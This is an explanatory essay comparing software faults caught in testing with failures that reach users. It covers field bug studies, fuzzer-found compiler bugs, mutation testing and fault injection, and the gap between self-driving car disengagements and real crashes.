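The most common reason for a hard fault was having too many combinations to test. Subversive also failed when a user compared a file with a symbolic link (a kind of shortcut) whose target file had moved. Testers could easily have reproduced this failure, but they would have had to pick the right sequence of operations out of an enormous number of legal ones.

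Other faults depended on details of the application that testers had no reason to think of. Subversive couldn't retrieve folders whose names ended in a space, and its specification didn't cover such names.

A third group depended on undocumented behaviour in the surrounding software. EclipseLink, an add-on that stores a program's data in a database, could crash under heavy load on one company's version of the Java virtual machine, which runs Java programs. That version sometimes reordered the steps of a procedure to run faster, which gave EclipseLink an incomplete result.

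Only two faults, both in Eclipse add-ons, needed conditions that no tester could have reproduced. In one, EclipseLink silently failed to create a database table for any piece of code containing a lambda expression. Java introduced lambda expressions in version 8, after the developers had built and tested EclipseLink.

Unknown conditions in the application or its surroundings together accounted for 10% to 20% of the faults in each group of products. By subtraction, about 57 to 69 of the 119 faults came from the large number of combinations. In OpenOffice, this cause accounted for 73% of the faults.

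In 78% of the hard faults, the failure involved something outside the program, most often a file or database (49%) or the operating system (20%). Gazzola and colleagues say people can observe these failures only with resources available in the field, but some of their own examples contradict this. OpenOffice crashed when opening a document of more than 375 pages, which a tester could have made by pasting the same chapter repeatedly. The other 22% could be just as obscure. For example, OpenOffice deleted any text in brackets when a user changed a paragraph in Verdana to bold italics.

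Users seldom had to do much to cause a failure. Gazzola and colleagues could count the necessary steps for 70 of the 83 failures, and 54 of those 70 took three steps or fewer once the program was in the right state. Tests that copied users' clicks and keystrokes exactly would still miss many of these failures if they ran on a clean machine with short documents. A realistic usage distribution therefore has to include users' files, operating systems and other software, as well as their actions.

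The 70% figure depends on the researchers' judgment of what a competent tester would try. Two of them classified the reports independently, and the whole team settled disagreements. This process can catch individual mistakes, but it can't correct for an opinion the team shares about what counts as hard. When they had no specification, they attributed a fault to an unknown condition in the application if the input seemed largely unrelated to the purpose of the function that failed. But a program that generates odd inputs automatically might well have tried a folder name ending in a space.

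The researchers excluded nearly four-fifths of the reports before the detailed study, including 85% of those for Eclipse. Among the excluded reports were those that contained only a memory dump and a stack trace, which programs typically produce when they crash. This probably distorts the mix of failures in the results, where wrong outputs and error messages made up 61% of the hard cases, and crashes and other breakdowns 34%. Gazzola and colleagues argue that missing details in the reports they kept would have made 70% an underestimate, but nobody can tell whether the excluded reports would have raised or lowered that figure.

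Gazzola and colleagues also classified only the faults that escaped testing, so their 70% figure can't show how closely those faults resembled the ones that testers found. Suppose a program starts with 900 easy faults and 100 hard ones, and testers find 96% of the easy faults but 17% of the hard ones. Users are left with 36 easy faults and 83 hard ones, the same split as in the study. With other detection rates, the same split could come from a program in which most faults were hard from the start. The 70% is still a reason to expect that more testing of the same sort would miss many of the remaining faults.

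### Failures missing from the record

Users can report only the failures they notice. In 44 of the 83 hard cases, the program kept running with no sign of a problem, and a user had to know what the correct result looked like to recognise the failure. Users may have missed many other silent failures. Crashes are much harder to overlook, so they probably make up a larger share of bug reports than of failures in use.

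The mix of reported failures also changes with time after release. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) sorted the triggers of failures in the operating system they studied by the stage of checking that should have caught the fault. If a customer's old application no longer ran, they counted it as a lapse in design and code review. If the system failed under heavy load or while recovering from an earlier error, they counted it as a gap in the system test. The triggers for each stage peaked at a different time after release. A researcher who collected reports for three months would therefore see a different mix of causes from one who continued for two years, and might blame a different stage of checking.

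Even a complete log of failures leaves the number of faults uncertain, because the failure rate is only the sum of the chances of failure from each mistake, as a Shape of Code post on coding mistakes explains. A failure rate of one in a thousand inputs could come from a single mistake, which one repair would remove, or from a hundred mistakes that each cause a failure once in 100,000 inputs, where fixing one would barely change the rate. Counting the faults requires tracing individual failures to their causes, as Adams did at IBM.

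## Planted and machine-found bugs compared with bugs users meet

Researchers can't tell from records made before and after a release how much the failures depend on the faults themselves and how much on testers' effort and customers' use of the product. In an experiment, they can hold effort and use constant by running the same tests on the same programs, with some faults that arose naturally and others that a machine found or planted.

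### How fuzzers find bugs in a compiler

The simplest fuzzers corrupt a valid file at random and wait for the program that reads it to crash. This works poorly on a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, because a compiler rejects invalid code. The most worrying compiler failures are also silent. In a miscompilation, the compiler produces instructions that do something other than what the programmer wrote, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the application misbehaves.

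A compiler fuzzer has to generate valid programs and detect when the compiler translates one wrongly. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes how four families of fuzzers do this for Clang/LLVM, a widely used C and C++ compiler. Csmith generates random programs and puts each one through several compilers. If the results disagree, at least one compiler has made a mistake. Yarpgen, from Intel, works in a similar way. The EMI tools take a program and an input, delete statements that the program never runs on that input, and check that the output stays the same. The Orange tools generate arithmetic whose answer they have already calculated.

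Marcozzi and colleagues recall that talks on compiler fuzzing often prompt questions about whether the bugs it finds matter. Sceptics argue that developers' ordinary tests and heavy use will already have exposed the serious bugs, and that real applications are unlikely to contain the strange code that triggers the rest.

### Compiling real programs with faulty compilers

To test this, Marcozzi and colleagues took 27 miscompilation bugs that fuzzers had found, 10 that users had reported after compiling their own applications, and 8 from Alive, a tool that tries to prove some of the compiler's optimisations correct. Developers had fixed all 45 bugs, so the researchers could build the compiler as it was just before and just after each fix. They used these versions to compile 309 packages from the Debian operating system, including the Apache web server and the search tool Grep, with more than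 10 million lines of code in total. They avoided packages that the compiler's developers regularly used for testing, since those tests might have exposed serious bugs before any fuzzer could.

The researchers first added warnings to the fixed compiler to show whether compiling a package reached the code that had been faulty and whether the conditions for a mistake arose there. They then compiled the package with the faulty and fixed compilers and compared the machine code. Where it differed, they ran the package's own tests on both compiled versions.

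| | Found by fuzzers | Reported by users | Found by Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs studied | 27 | 10 | 8 |
| Bugs in code that the compiler used on at least one package | 27 | 8 | 7 |
| Bugs whose conditions may have arisen | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| Bugs that changed at least one compiled package | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of all compilations that came out different | 5.8% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| Test failures in the 309 packages | 1 | 1 | 0 |

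The one test failure caused by a fuzzer-found bug was in the Z shell, a program for typing commands. The compiler had moved an instruction out of a loop, which made the shell reject a valid expression. The failure caused by a user-reported bug was in the database LevelDB, which lost the end of a file name and tried to write its data to a directory.

Surprised by so few failures, the researchers repeated the experiment on SQLite, a database with an unusually thorough set of tests. One more fuzzer-found bug caused a failure, which brought the number of bugs that had caused failures to two from fuzzers and one from other sources. However, the compiler had mistranslated SQLite's test code, not the database itself. When the test needed the remainder from dividing 232 by 78, it got 254 instead of 76.

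Of the fuzzer-found bugs, 44% changed at least one real package, compared with 22% of the other bugs. If the sceptics were right, few of the fuzzer-found bugs should have done so. The study doesn't show that fuzzers find more important bugs than users do, because a gap of that size could easily arise by chance among 45 bugs, but it contains no sign that they find less important ones.

Some of the table's rows are fairer comparisons than others. The researchers could write an exact check for a bug's conditions for only 5 of the 27 fuzzer-found bugs, against 10 of the other 18. For the rest, the check could give false alarms, which inflates the fuzzers' 22. The share of compilations that came out different depends heavily on a few bugs, much as Adams found for failures at IBM. Two fuzzer-found bugs account for 329 of that group's 477 changed compilations, and one user-reported bug accounts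 for 52 of its group's 56.

The machine code can also change without the package behaving differently, because developers who fix a compiler bug often disable some harmless optimisations along with the faulty one. The researchers inspected a sample of the changes by hand and tried to construct inputs that would make the two versions of a package behave differently. Most of these changes either had no effect on what the package did or would have affected it only in very particular circumstances.

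Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that developers of a mature compiler have already fixed the bugs that common code triggers, so users and fuzzers find only rare ones. A rare bug triggered by one person's application would then be no more likely to recur in someone else's than one triggered by a random program. If so, the result might not hold for a new compiler, whose users would still run into common bugs.

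The study could also have missed harm. In the 39 packages where the researchers could measure coverage reliably, the typical test suite ran just under half of the code, and about 13% of attempts to run a package's tests broke down for unrelated reasons. Restricting the study to fixed bugs may have favoured the fuzzers, because developers may leave the most trivial fuzzer-found bugs unfixed.

The experiment also did not cover deliberate attacks. One of the Orange bugs changed none of the 309 packages, but Bauer and colleagues, whose work Marcozzi and colleagues cite, used it to demonstrate a backdoor. They wrote innocent-looking code that the compiler would mistranslate to the attacker's advantage.

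Developers' severity ratings were a poor guide to how many compilations a bug changed. Bugs they marked as serious enough to block a release changed 0.8% of compilations, compared with 6% for those marked normal. The sample included only four release blockers, but three of them were reported by users, and none of those three changed any package.

### Small artificial mistakes

Fuzzers find faults that programmers made by accident. Researchers who want to judge a test suite often need more faults than they can find, so they make their own. One kind is a mutant, a copy of a program with one small change, such as a different operator or a missing statement. A test suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

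Suppose the hotel's billing program gives a discount for stays of more than seven nights. In one mutant, the discount applies to stays of seven nights or more. Tests with a three-night stay and a ten-night stay would pass on both programs and so miss the mutant. A test with a seven-night stay would detect it, and would also catch the same mistake if a programmer made it by accident.

Mutants are useful only if the tests that detect them also tend to detect real faults. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) concluded that mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. But only one of the programs they studied, with about 6,000 lines of code, contained real faults. Other researchers later used a different mutation tool on the same program and found only a weak relationship between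 detecting mutants and detecting real faults.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 357 real faults from five Java programs with 230,000 mutants, which are copies of a program with a small artificial change. Developers who fix a fault usually add a test that would have exposed it. The researchers ran the developers' tests on the mutants with and without this added test. If the added test detected mutants that the other tests had missed, they called the real fault coupled to those mutants. They found that 73% of the real faults were coupled to mutants.

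Part of this came from new tests running more of the program. An extra test that reached new code detected additional mutants 94% of the time, and 28 of them on average, compared with 59% of the time and two on average for a test that reached no new code. Very few mutants, out of hundreds, may therefore represent a given real fault.

No mutant matched the other 95 faults. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation tools could have matched 32 of them, for example by swapping two arguments in a function call. They saw no practical way to imitate the remaining 63, about 17% of all the faults. In 37 of these, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, which had to be reworked or rewritten. A subtler fault was in a program that checked whether either of two numbers was zero by testing whether their product was zero. On a computer, the product of two nonzero numbers can come out as zero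 if it is too large or too small to store.

The researchers also generated some 35,000 test suites automatically and compared those that detected a given real fault with those that missed it. They counted only mutants in code that both suites ran, so that running more code gave a suite no advantage. For 182 of the 194 faults they could study this way, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores. The score was a useful but imperfect guide to whether a suite detected the fault. Depending on the program, a suite that detected the fault had a 66% to 81% chance of outscoring one that missed it, where 50% would make the score worthless.

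These were faults that developers had repaired and could reproduce with an automatic test. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 apparent repairs and discarded more than two-thirds of them, often because the old code would no longer compile or no test exposed the fault. Many of the field failures that Gazzola and colleagues studied depended on a customer's files or operating system, and such failures would seldom survive this selection.

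### Do mutants look like real faults?

*Mutations* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) compared mutants with the changes programmers make when they repair bugs. The researchers sampled changes from more than 5,000 open-source programs in C, Java, Python and Haskell, and measured them in tokens, the names, numbers and symbols that make up code. A typical repair altered three or four tokens, whereas most mutants alter one. Replacing one operator with another, such as "less than" with "greater than", is a textbook mutation, but it made up less than 1% of the changes in every language, even among small repairs confined to one place.

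The size of a repair, like the number of faults, depends partly on who makes the repair. Gopinath and colleagues also used a program to separate repairs from other changes, and it was right about 79% of the time. The repairs were about the same size as other changes, so the study may partly have measured how programmers edit code in general. But even if we allow generously for these problems, single operator swaps would still not be common.

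Yet Just and colleagues found that mutants with swapped operators were among those most often coupled to real faults. This is probably because a test has to be thorough to detect them. To distinguish "more than seven nights" from "seven or more", a test has to check what happens at exactly seven nights, and a programmer could get that case wrong in many ways unrelated to the operator.

Gopinath and colleagues acknowledged that the difference in form wouldn't matter if tests that detect mutants also detect real faults. But they worried that real faults might be concentrated among the minority of complicated mistakes that such tests miss, and thought the evidence they had was too weak to rule this out. Just and colleagues partly answer that worry, at least for well-tested Java programs.

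Later studies often compare behaviour directly. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) scores the similarity of a mutant and a real security flaw by looking at which tests each one causes to fail. The score, called the Ochiai coefficient, is

(number of tests that fail on both) / √(number that fail on the flaw × number that fail on the mutant).

If the flaw makes four tests fail, the mutant makes nine fail, and three of those tests are the same, the score is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. The score reaches 1 only when both make exactly the same tests fail, which can happen even if the two pieces of code look completely different. Even with a score of 1, the two faults may affect users differently in ways the tests don't detect.

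Some of the gap between mutants and real faults comes from limits in the mutation tools. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), existing mutation operators could reproduce only 20% of the faults in collections of bugs from deep-learning programs. The figure rose to 43% without two collections that the mutation tool was unlikely to match, one of which used a framework it didn't support.

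### Planting faults to see whether a system copes

Engineers also plant faults in finished systems, a practice called fault injection, to find out whether the rest of the system copes when one component goes wrong. These artificial faults must meet a stricter standard than those in mutation testing, because an engineer who wants to know how a database will behave in service needs faults like those that remain after testing.

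Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, examined an advanced method of injecting faults that uses 13 types of fault, chosen because they are common in the field. He planted about 76,000 faults, one at a time, in the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL and in RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices. He then ran 50 of the developers' own tests on each faulty version and counted a fault as unrepresentative if more than half of the tests failed, because developers would easily have found it before release.

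By this standard, 15% of the faults in MySQL, 23% in PostgreSQL and 72% in RTEMS were unrepresentative. RTEMS is much smaller and its tests are more thorough, so fewer faults could go undetected. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) reports the same result, with 72% as the upper figure.

The standard was lenient, because a developer would normally investigate even one failed test, so a fault that makes 20 out of 50 tests fail has little chance of reaching users. Natella's follow-up figures for MySQL imply that only about 30% of its planted faults escaped all 50 tests. If failing even one test made a fault unrepresentative, the share of unrepresentative faults would be about 70% instead of 15%. The full MySQL suite had 469 tests and would presumably have caught more.

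The faults Natella planted were divided among the 13 types in much the same way whether they were easily detected or well hidden, but the two groups tended to be in different files and functions. He could therefore improve the selection by using simple measures of the code, such as a function's length and its number of connections to other functions, to predict where faults would escape the tests. *iBiR* (2020) also selects faults by location, using bug reports to decide where to plant them. With 100 planted faults per bug, this method produced at least one fault coupled to the real bug in 36% of cases, compared with less than 1% for ordinary mutants.

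Natella checked more than 9,000 of his hidden faults by running MySQL with each one for half an hour under a heavy workload that imitates business transactions. Only 2.4% caused a failure. This supports his assumption that faults which escape the tests are hard to find by other means too. But it also means that his method selects faults that rarely affect users. Though these may be typical of the faults that remain in a released product, Adams's figures suggest that most failures come from a small number of atypical faults. Natella never compared his planted faults with those that MySQL's users reported.

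### Bugs written by language models

Language models can write more elaborate bugs than a mutation tool can, and some researchers now use them because mutants have become too easy to repair. In a pilot for *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), leading models repaired at least 90% of mutant-style bugs, so the researchers had a language model write harder bugs that span several lines.

A harder bug isn't necessarily more realistic. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults planted by a language model with faults planted by a tool that follows fixed rules in OpenStack, a system for running cloud computing services. The model could use the surrounding code to rewrite how a component handled errors, a change for which the tool would have needed a purpose-built rule. But the model sometimes made several changes at once or replaced too much of the original code. A change that stops a service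 from starting tests something very different from a small mistake that lets the service keep running with wrong data.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether computer chip designs, which engineers write as code, met their specifications. For 42 designs he had both a mutant, which is a planted bug, and a bug that a language model had made while trying to write the design correctly. In 504 reviews of each kind, the reviewers missed the accidental bug 28 times (5.6%) and the mutant 9 times (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to spot because each is one visibly wrong symbol in otherwise good code, whereas a model's own mistake is surrounded by code that it wrote to look right.

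The 504 judgements in each group concern only 42 bugs, so a few unusual designs could have influenced the result, although ten of the 12 reviewers showed the same pattern. Nobody planted the accidental bugs, but simulation exposed them all, and no customer ever used a chip that contained one. Mahmud also found that half of the bugs the reviewers seemed to have missed in his original set of 120 designs were errors in the answer key. These were in six designs that worked but had failed only because of quirks in the simulator.

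Resembling a real bug in form is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an artificial bug to be a useful stand-in. Operator swaps almost never look like real repairs, but they help to show which of two test suites is better at detecting real faults. The faults planted in RTEMS copied types that are common in the field, but the developers' tests would have caught most of them immediately. A good stand-in for one purpose can also be misleading for another. Mahmud's mutants would be adequate for showing that a reviewer can detect bugs at all, but using them to estimate how many accidental bugs a reviewer would miss would give only a third of the true number.

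## Self-driving cars: disengagements in testing and crashes on the road

Companies test self-driving cars on the streets where they hope to run them, among ordinary drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The situations a car encounters in testing are much closer to real use than a fuzzer's random programs are to a customer's code. The outcomes are less realistic, because a test driver takes over when the situation looks dangerous. Engineers call the switch from automated driving to the test driver a disengagement, whether the driver or the car initiates it. A disengagement usually ends the danger, so nobody sees whether the car would have crashed.

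### What companies had to report

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their disengagements and automated mileage every year, and each collision within ten business days. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) explains that the annual reports left out simulations and tests on private roads or in other states. The reports also left out cars in commercial service, so nobody could use them to compare a company's disengagements before and after release.

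It is hard to establish which disengagements counted, because accounts of California's rule differ. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its 2026 rule changes, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of automated driving, including routine and precautionary ones. But in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), all Waymo employees, wrote that California's definition covered only certain disengagements relevant to safety. Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving project.

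Waymo appears to have applied the narrower definition. Schwall and colleagues counted every disengagement in 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, mostly in 2019. They don't give the total, but the 27 disengagements they focus on made up less than 0.1% of it, so there were more than 27,000, or at least one every 230 miles. In California, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Waymo had recently reported one every 11,000 miles. Differences between Phoenix and California are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 50 times. Waymo probably never publicly reported most of the times a driver took over.

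### Disengagements and accidents by company

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed the California reports for September 2014 to November 2016. The twelve companies that filed reports had 144 cars, which drove 1,116,605 miles, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. The table adds up the paper's figures for the eight companies with enough disengagements to analyse.

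| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Accidents reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | 1,918 | 2,067 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 1,360 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Delphi | 19,751 | 572 | 35 | 1 |
| Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 35 | 14 |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 135 | 41 | 1 |
| Volkswagen | 14,946 | 260 | 57 | 0 |
| Waymo | 1,060,200 | 464 | 2,285 | 25 |

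Bosch and Mercedes-Benz had 64% of the disengagements and no accidents, while Waymo and General Motors' Cruise had 14% of the disengagements and 39 of the 42 accidents. But Bosch and Mercedes-Benz drove only about 4,300 miles between them, which weakens the contrast. The expected number of accidents over that distance would be 0.1 at Waymo's accident rate and about six at Cruise's.

Delphi and Cruise are a better comparison because both companies' cars disengaged about once every 35 miles. Cruise had 14 accidents and Delphi had one, although Delphi drove almost twice as far. At Cruise's ratio of accidents to disengagements, Delphi would have had about 28 accidents.

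Factors other than the quality of the cars could explain the difference. One company may have tested on harder streets than the other, and Banerjee and colleagues warn that companies could interpret a "failure" of the technology or a threat to "safe operation" differently. Cruise and Bosch labelled all their disengagements as planned tests, but Banerjee and colleagues believe that only the tests were planned and the disengagements arose naturally. Whatever the explanation, nobody could have used the disengagement rate to predict which of the two companies would have more accidents.

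More than 80% of the accidents occurred at a relative speed below 10 miles per hour, and none caused a serious injury. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the self-driving cars had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. But their figure for human drivers covered only crashes on highways and freeways, whereas the companies had to report any crash on any road.

### Causes of disengagements and causes of crashes

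Banerjee and colleagues also sorted disengagements by cause, using a program that matched phrases in the companies' reports to a dictionary of faults. They attributed 64% of disengagements to the car's machine learning. Perception errors, such as misreading a traffic light or lane marking, accounted for about 44% of all disengagements, and planning and control errors for about 20%. Most of the rest came from ordinary hardware and software faults, such as a program that froze.

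The 64% figure rests on less evidence than the total of 5,328 disengagements suggests. The published breakdown by company leaves out Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and Cruise, which had 70% of the disengagements. It includes Tesla, but 98% of Tesla's disengagements had no identifiable cause. The weighted average for the other four companies, which had 1,431 disengagements in total, is 64%.

Even these four companies recorded different things. At Volkswagen, the car started every reported disengagement, and 83% of them came from hardware or software faults. At Waymo, the test driver started half, and hardware and software faults accounted for 36%. A computer can detect that one of its programs has frozen much more easily than it can detect that it has overlooked a cyclist. If a company logs only the disengagements that the car starts, its log will therefore overrepresent frozen programs and underrepresent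 overlooked cyclists.

Crash reports give a very different picture of causes. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) studied 168 crashes in California from 2015 to 2019 in which the car was driving itself until the collision or until the driver took over. Only 41 of the crashes (24%) involved a disengagement. The other 127 did not, so even a complete disengagement report would have left them out. Some of the 41 appeared only in the collision reports and not in the companies' annual disengagement reports.

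| Cause of the disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Precaution by the test driver | 19 |
| Reckless road user | 16 |
| Unwanted movement by the car | 3 |
| Planned test | 2 |
| Error by the test driver | 1 |

Song and colleagues attributed none of these disengagements to a problem with the car's perception, hardware or software. This contrasts with the 64% figure, so the problems that make drivers take over seem unrelated to the ones that lead to crashes.

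Much of the gap comes from how disengagements are labeled. Banerjee and colleagues counted a disengagement as a machine-learning failure when the company attributed it to "a recklessly behaving road user", because the car has to interpret its surroundings. By that rule, the 16 disengagements for reckless road users would also be machine-learning failures. The three unwanted movements probably would be too, since they are hard to explain without some fault in the car, and the total would then be 19 of the 41, or 46%. The label "precaution" describes the driver's motive but leaves open whether the car was doing anything wrong.

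Even after the relabelling, hardware and software faults appear to be less common before crashes than among disengagements in general. They caused about a third of the disengagements that Banerjee and colleagues classified. If such faults were as likely as other causes to precede a crash, they should have appeared in about 14 of the 41 crashes. Song and colleagues found none, although a few may have been labelled "precaution". A driver has time to take over when the software freezes on a clear road, but may have less than a second when another car swerves into the lane.

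Khattak, Fontaine and Smith, in *Exploratory Investigation of Disengagements and Crashes in Autonomous Vehicles Under Mixed Traffic*, reached a compatible result with a nested logit model, which estimates how circumstances change the odds of each possible outcome. The outcomes were a disengagement with a crash, a disengagement without a crash, and a crash without a disengagement. Software failures and the behaviour of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. They conclude that disengaging is part of how these cars stay safe with current technology.

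The study also used Californian data, so it does not give much independent support. Because its model has no outcome for uneventful driving, it can't show whether cars with more software failures have more crashes per mile.

### What would have happened without the driver

To find out which disengagements mattered, engineers need to know what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Waymo estimates this with counterfactual simulation, which Schwall and colleagues describe step by step.

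The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment the driver took over. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version the car was running that day and works out where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. A program then checks whether this path overlaps the recorded path of anyone else on the road.

An overlap in the simulation doesn't necessarily mean the vehicles would have crashed. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement near a crossing, and the test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so takes over and keeps going. In the simulation, the car continues to slow, and the vehicle behind follows its recorded path through it. Its driver had no reason to brake on the day, but would have braked if the car ahead had slowed. When paths overlap, Waymo therefore replaces the other road user's recorded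 path with the output of a model of how people react to danger, including their reaction time and how hard they can brake or swerve. If the two still touch, analysts estimate the severity of the impact from its speed and angle and from what the car hit.

In simulation, more than 99.9% of disengagements ended without contact. Schwall and colleagues combined the rest with every actual contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a parked car. This gave 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. In two of the 29, the car had actually been in a collision after the driver took over, but they counted the simulated collision because it was worse.

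| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (one vehicle crossing or turning into another's path) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reversing into the car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

If the simulations are right, the test drivers prevented or softened 14 of 15 angled collisions and 9 of 10 sideswipes, but only 2 of 16 rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions were harder to prevent because in all 14 that actually happened, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in eight of them the Waymo car was standing still. A driver can brake when someone ahead runs a stop sign, but a driver waiting at a red light can do almost nothing about a car approaching from behind.

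Rear-end collisions made up 78% of the actual contacts but only 34% of the actual and simulated contacts combined, where angled collisions were almost as common. The driver's presence also made the crash record look milder. Waymo judged that 4 of the 18 actual contacts had at least a 10% chance of causing an injury, compared with 13 of the 29 simulated ones. In the most severe collision, which was simulated, another car turned left across the Waymo car's path.

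The distortion also varies with how alert the drivers are. Waymo selects test drivers with good records, trains them in defensive driving and monitors them for drowsiness, so they probably prevent more crashes than an ordinary driver would. Banerjee and colleagues found that test drivers at Waymo and Mercedes-Benz reacted slightly more slowly as the miles accumulated, perhaps because they came to trust the car, though the correlations were weak (0.19 and 0.11). If drivers relax as a system improves, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will end in crashes, and the crash record will understate the improvement.

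Counterfactual simulation has its own weaknesses. Waymo's model gives each road user a single response to a given situation, but real people's responses vary, and a moment's inattention can turn a near miss into a collision. Some results also depend on the analysts' judgement. In the simulated head-on collision, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. The analysts assumed that the other driver was drunk or exhausted and would not have swerved, so in the simulation the oncoming car hit the stationary Waymo car at 29 miles per hour.

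Collisions the simulations missed could matter more than false alarms. The simulations predicted no contact after at least 27,000 disengagements. If one in a thousand of those would have ended in contact, the number of contacts the drivers prevented would nearly double. Outsiders can't check how likely this is, because the models of human behaviour belong to Waymo. Even so, 14 of 18 collisions on the road were rear-end collisions, compared with 2 of 29 in simulation, and errors in the model are unlikely to account for a difference that large.

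### Cars with no driver

Waymo has greatly expanded its driverless taxi service since 2020, so researchers can check which crashes happen when no test driver can intervene. The company publishes a running comparison with human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

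The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's driverless cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 human drivers would have had. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had. Front-to-rear crashes therefore made up about half of the Waymo cars' injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. An earlier Waymo paper by Kusano and colleagues, covering 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026).

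Airbag inflations are more useful than injuries for comparing this record with the one from testing. A test car always has at least one person in it, while a driverless taxi is often empty on its way to the next customer, so it has no occupant to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars were empty when they crashed, compared with 3% of supervised ones. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Schwall and colleagues also marked every event in which an airbag in any vehicle had inflated or, in a simulation, probably would have.

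| Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | Mostly with test drivers, 2019–20 (actual and simulated) | Driverless, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 6.1 million | 271.3 million |
| Rear-end | 2 | 34 |
| Angled or at an intersection | 5 | 12 |
| Head-on | 1 | 9 |
| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 0 | 19 |
| Other | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 79 |

The simulations had suggested that, without a test driver, most serious collisions would involve vehicles crossing or turning. In the driverless service, only 12 of 79 did. Per mile, rear-end crashes fell to just over a third of their earlier rate, and angled or intersection crashes fell to about a twentieth. These ratios are rough because the earlier rates are based on only eight events and the two sources define crash types slightly differently. The driverless cars also drove in more cities.

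Waymo adds each disengagement to a library of scenarios, fixes the software where a simulation reveals a weakness, and tests later versions against the library. Its engineers therefore had the best opportunity to eliminate the collisions that drivers prevented in 2019. Successful repairs would produce this mismatch between testing and use, as they do with ordinary software, but so would simulations that exaggerated the danger at intersections. The published figures aren't enough to separate these two explanations, because nobody has reported how the 2019 software would have driven without supervision.

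Crash records from testing gave a fair idea of the most common kind of driverless crash. In 92% of the crashes that Song and colleagues studied, another road user ran into the self-driving car, and in 40% the car had stopped first. Jang, who was not writing for any of the companies, found a similar pattern in rear-end crashes after cars began to drive without a human driver. Among those that caused a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. Human drivers hit the vehicle in front as often as they are hit from behind.

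Jang compared the mix of crashes in the reports that all operators of automated cars must file with the federal government with the mix in a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. The study still depends partly on the companies, because their staff wrote the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions, and its results matched the reports' structured data on the type of crash only 74% of the time. The finding about single-vehicle crashes held up when Jang corrected for these errors, but the finding about turning vehicles was harder to confirm because the structured data don't record which way each vehicle was heading.

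Waymo was also responsible for 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison, so the result may not apply to other companies. Because the study compares mixes of crashes, it can't show whether the cars crash more or less often. The best check on that from outside Waymo is a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Jang cites. It found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years.

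### Why California stopped counting disengagements

In February 2026 the DMV published the last disengagement reports under the old rules. They cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California. According to the California State Assembly, 4.192 million of those miles were driverless. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go…* lists the figures for three companies.

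| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

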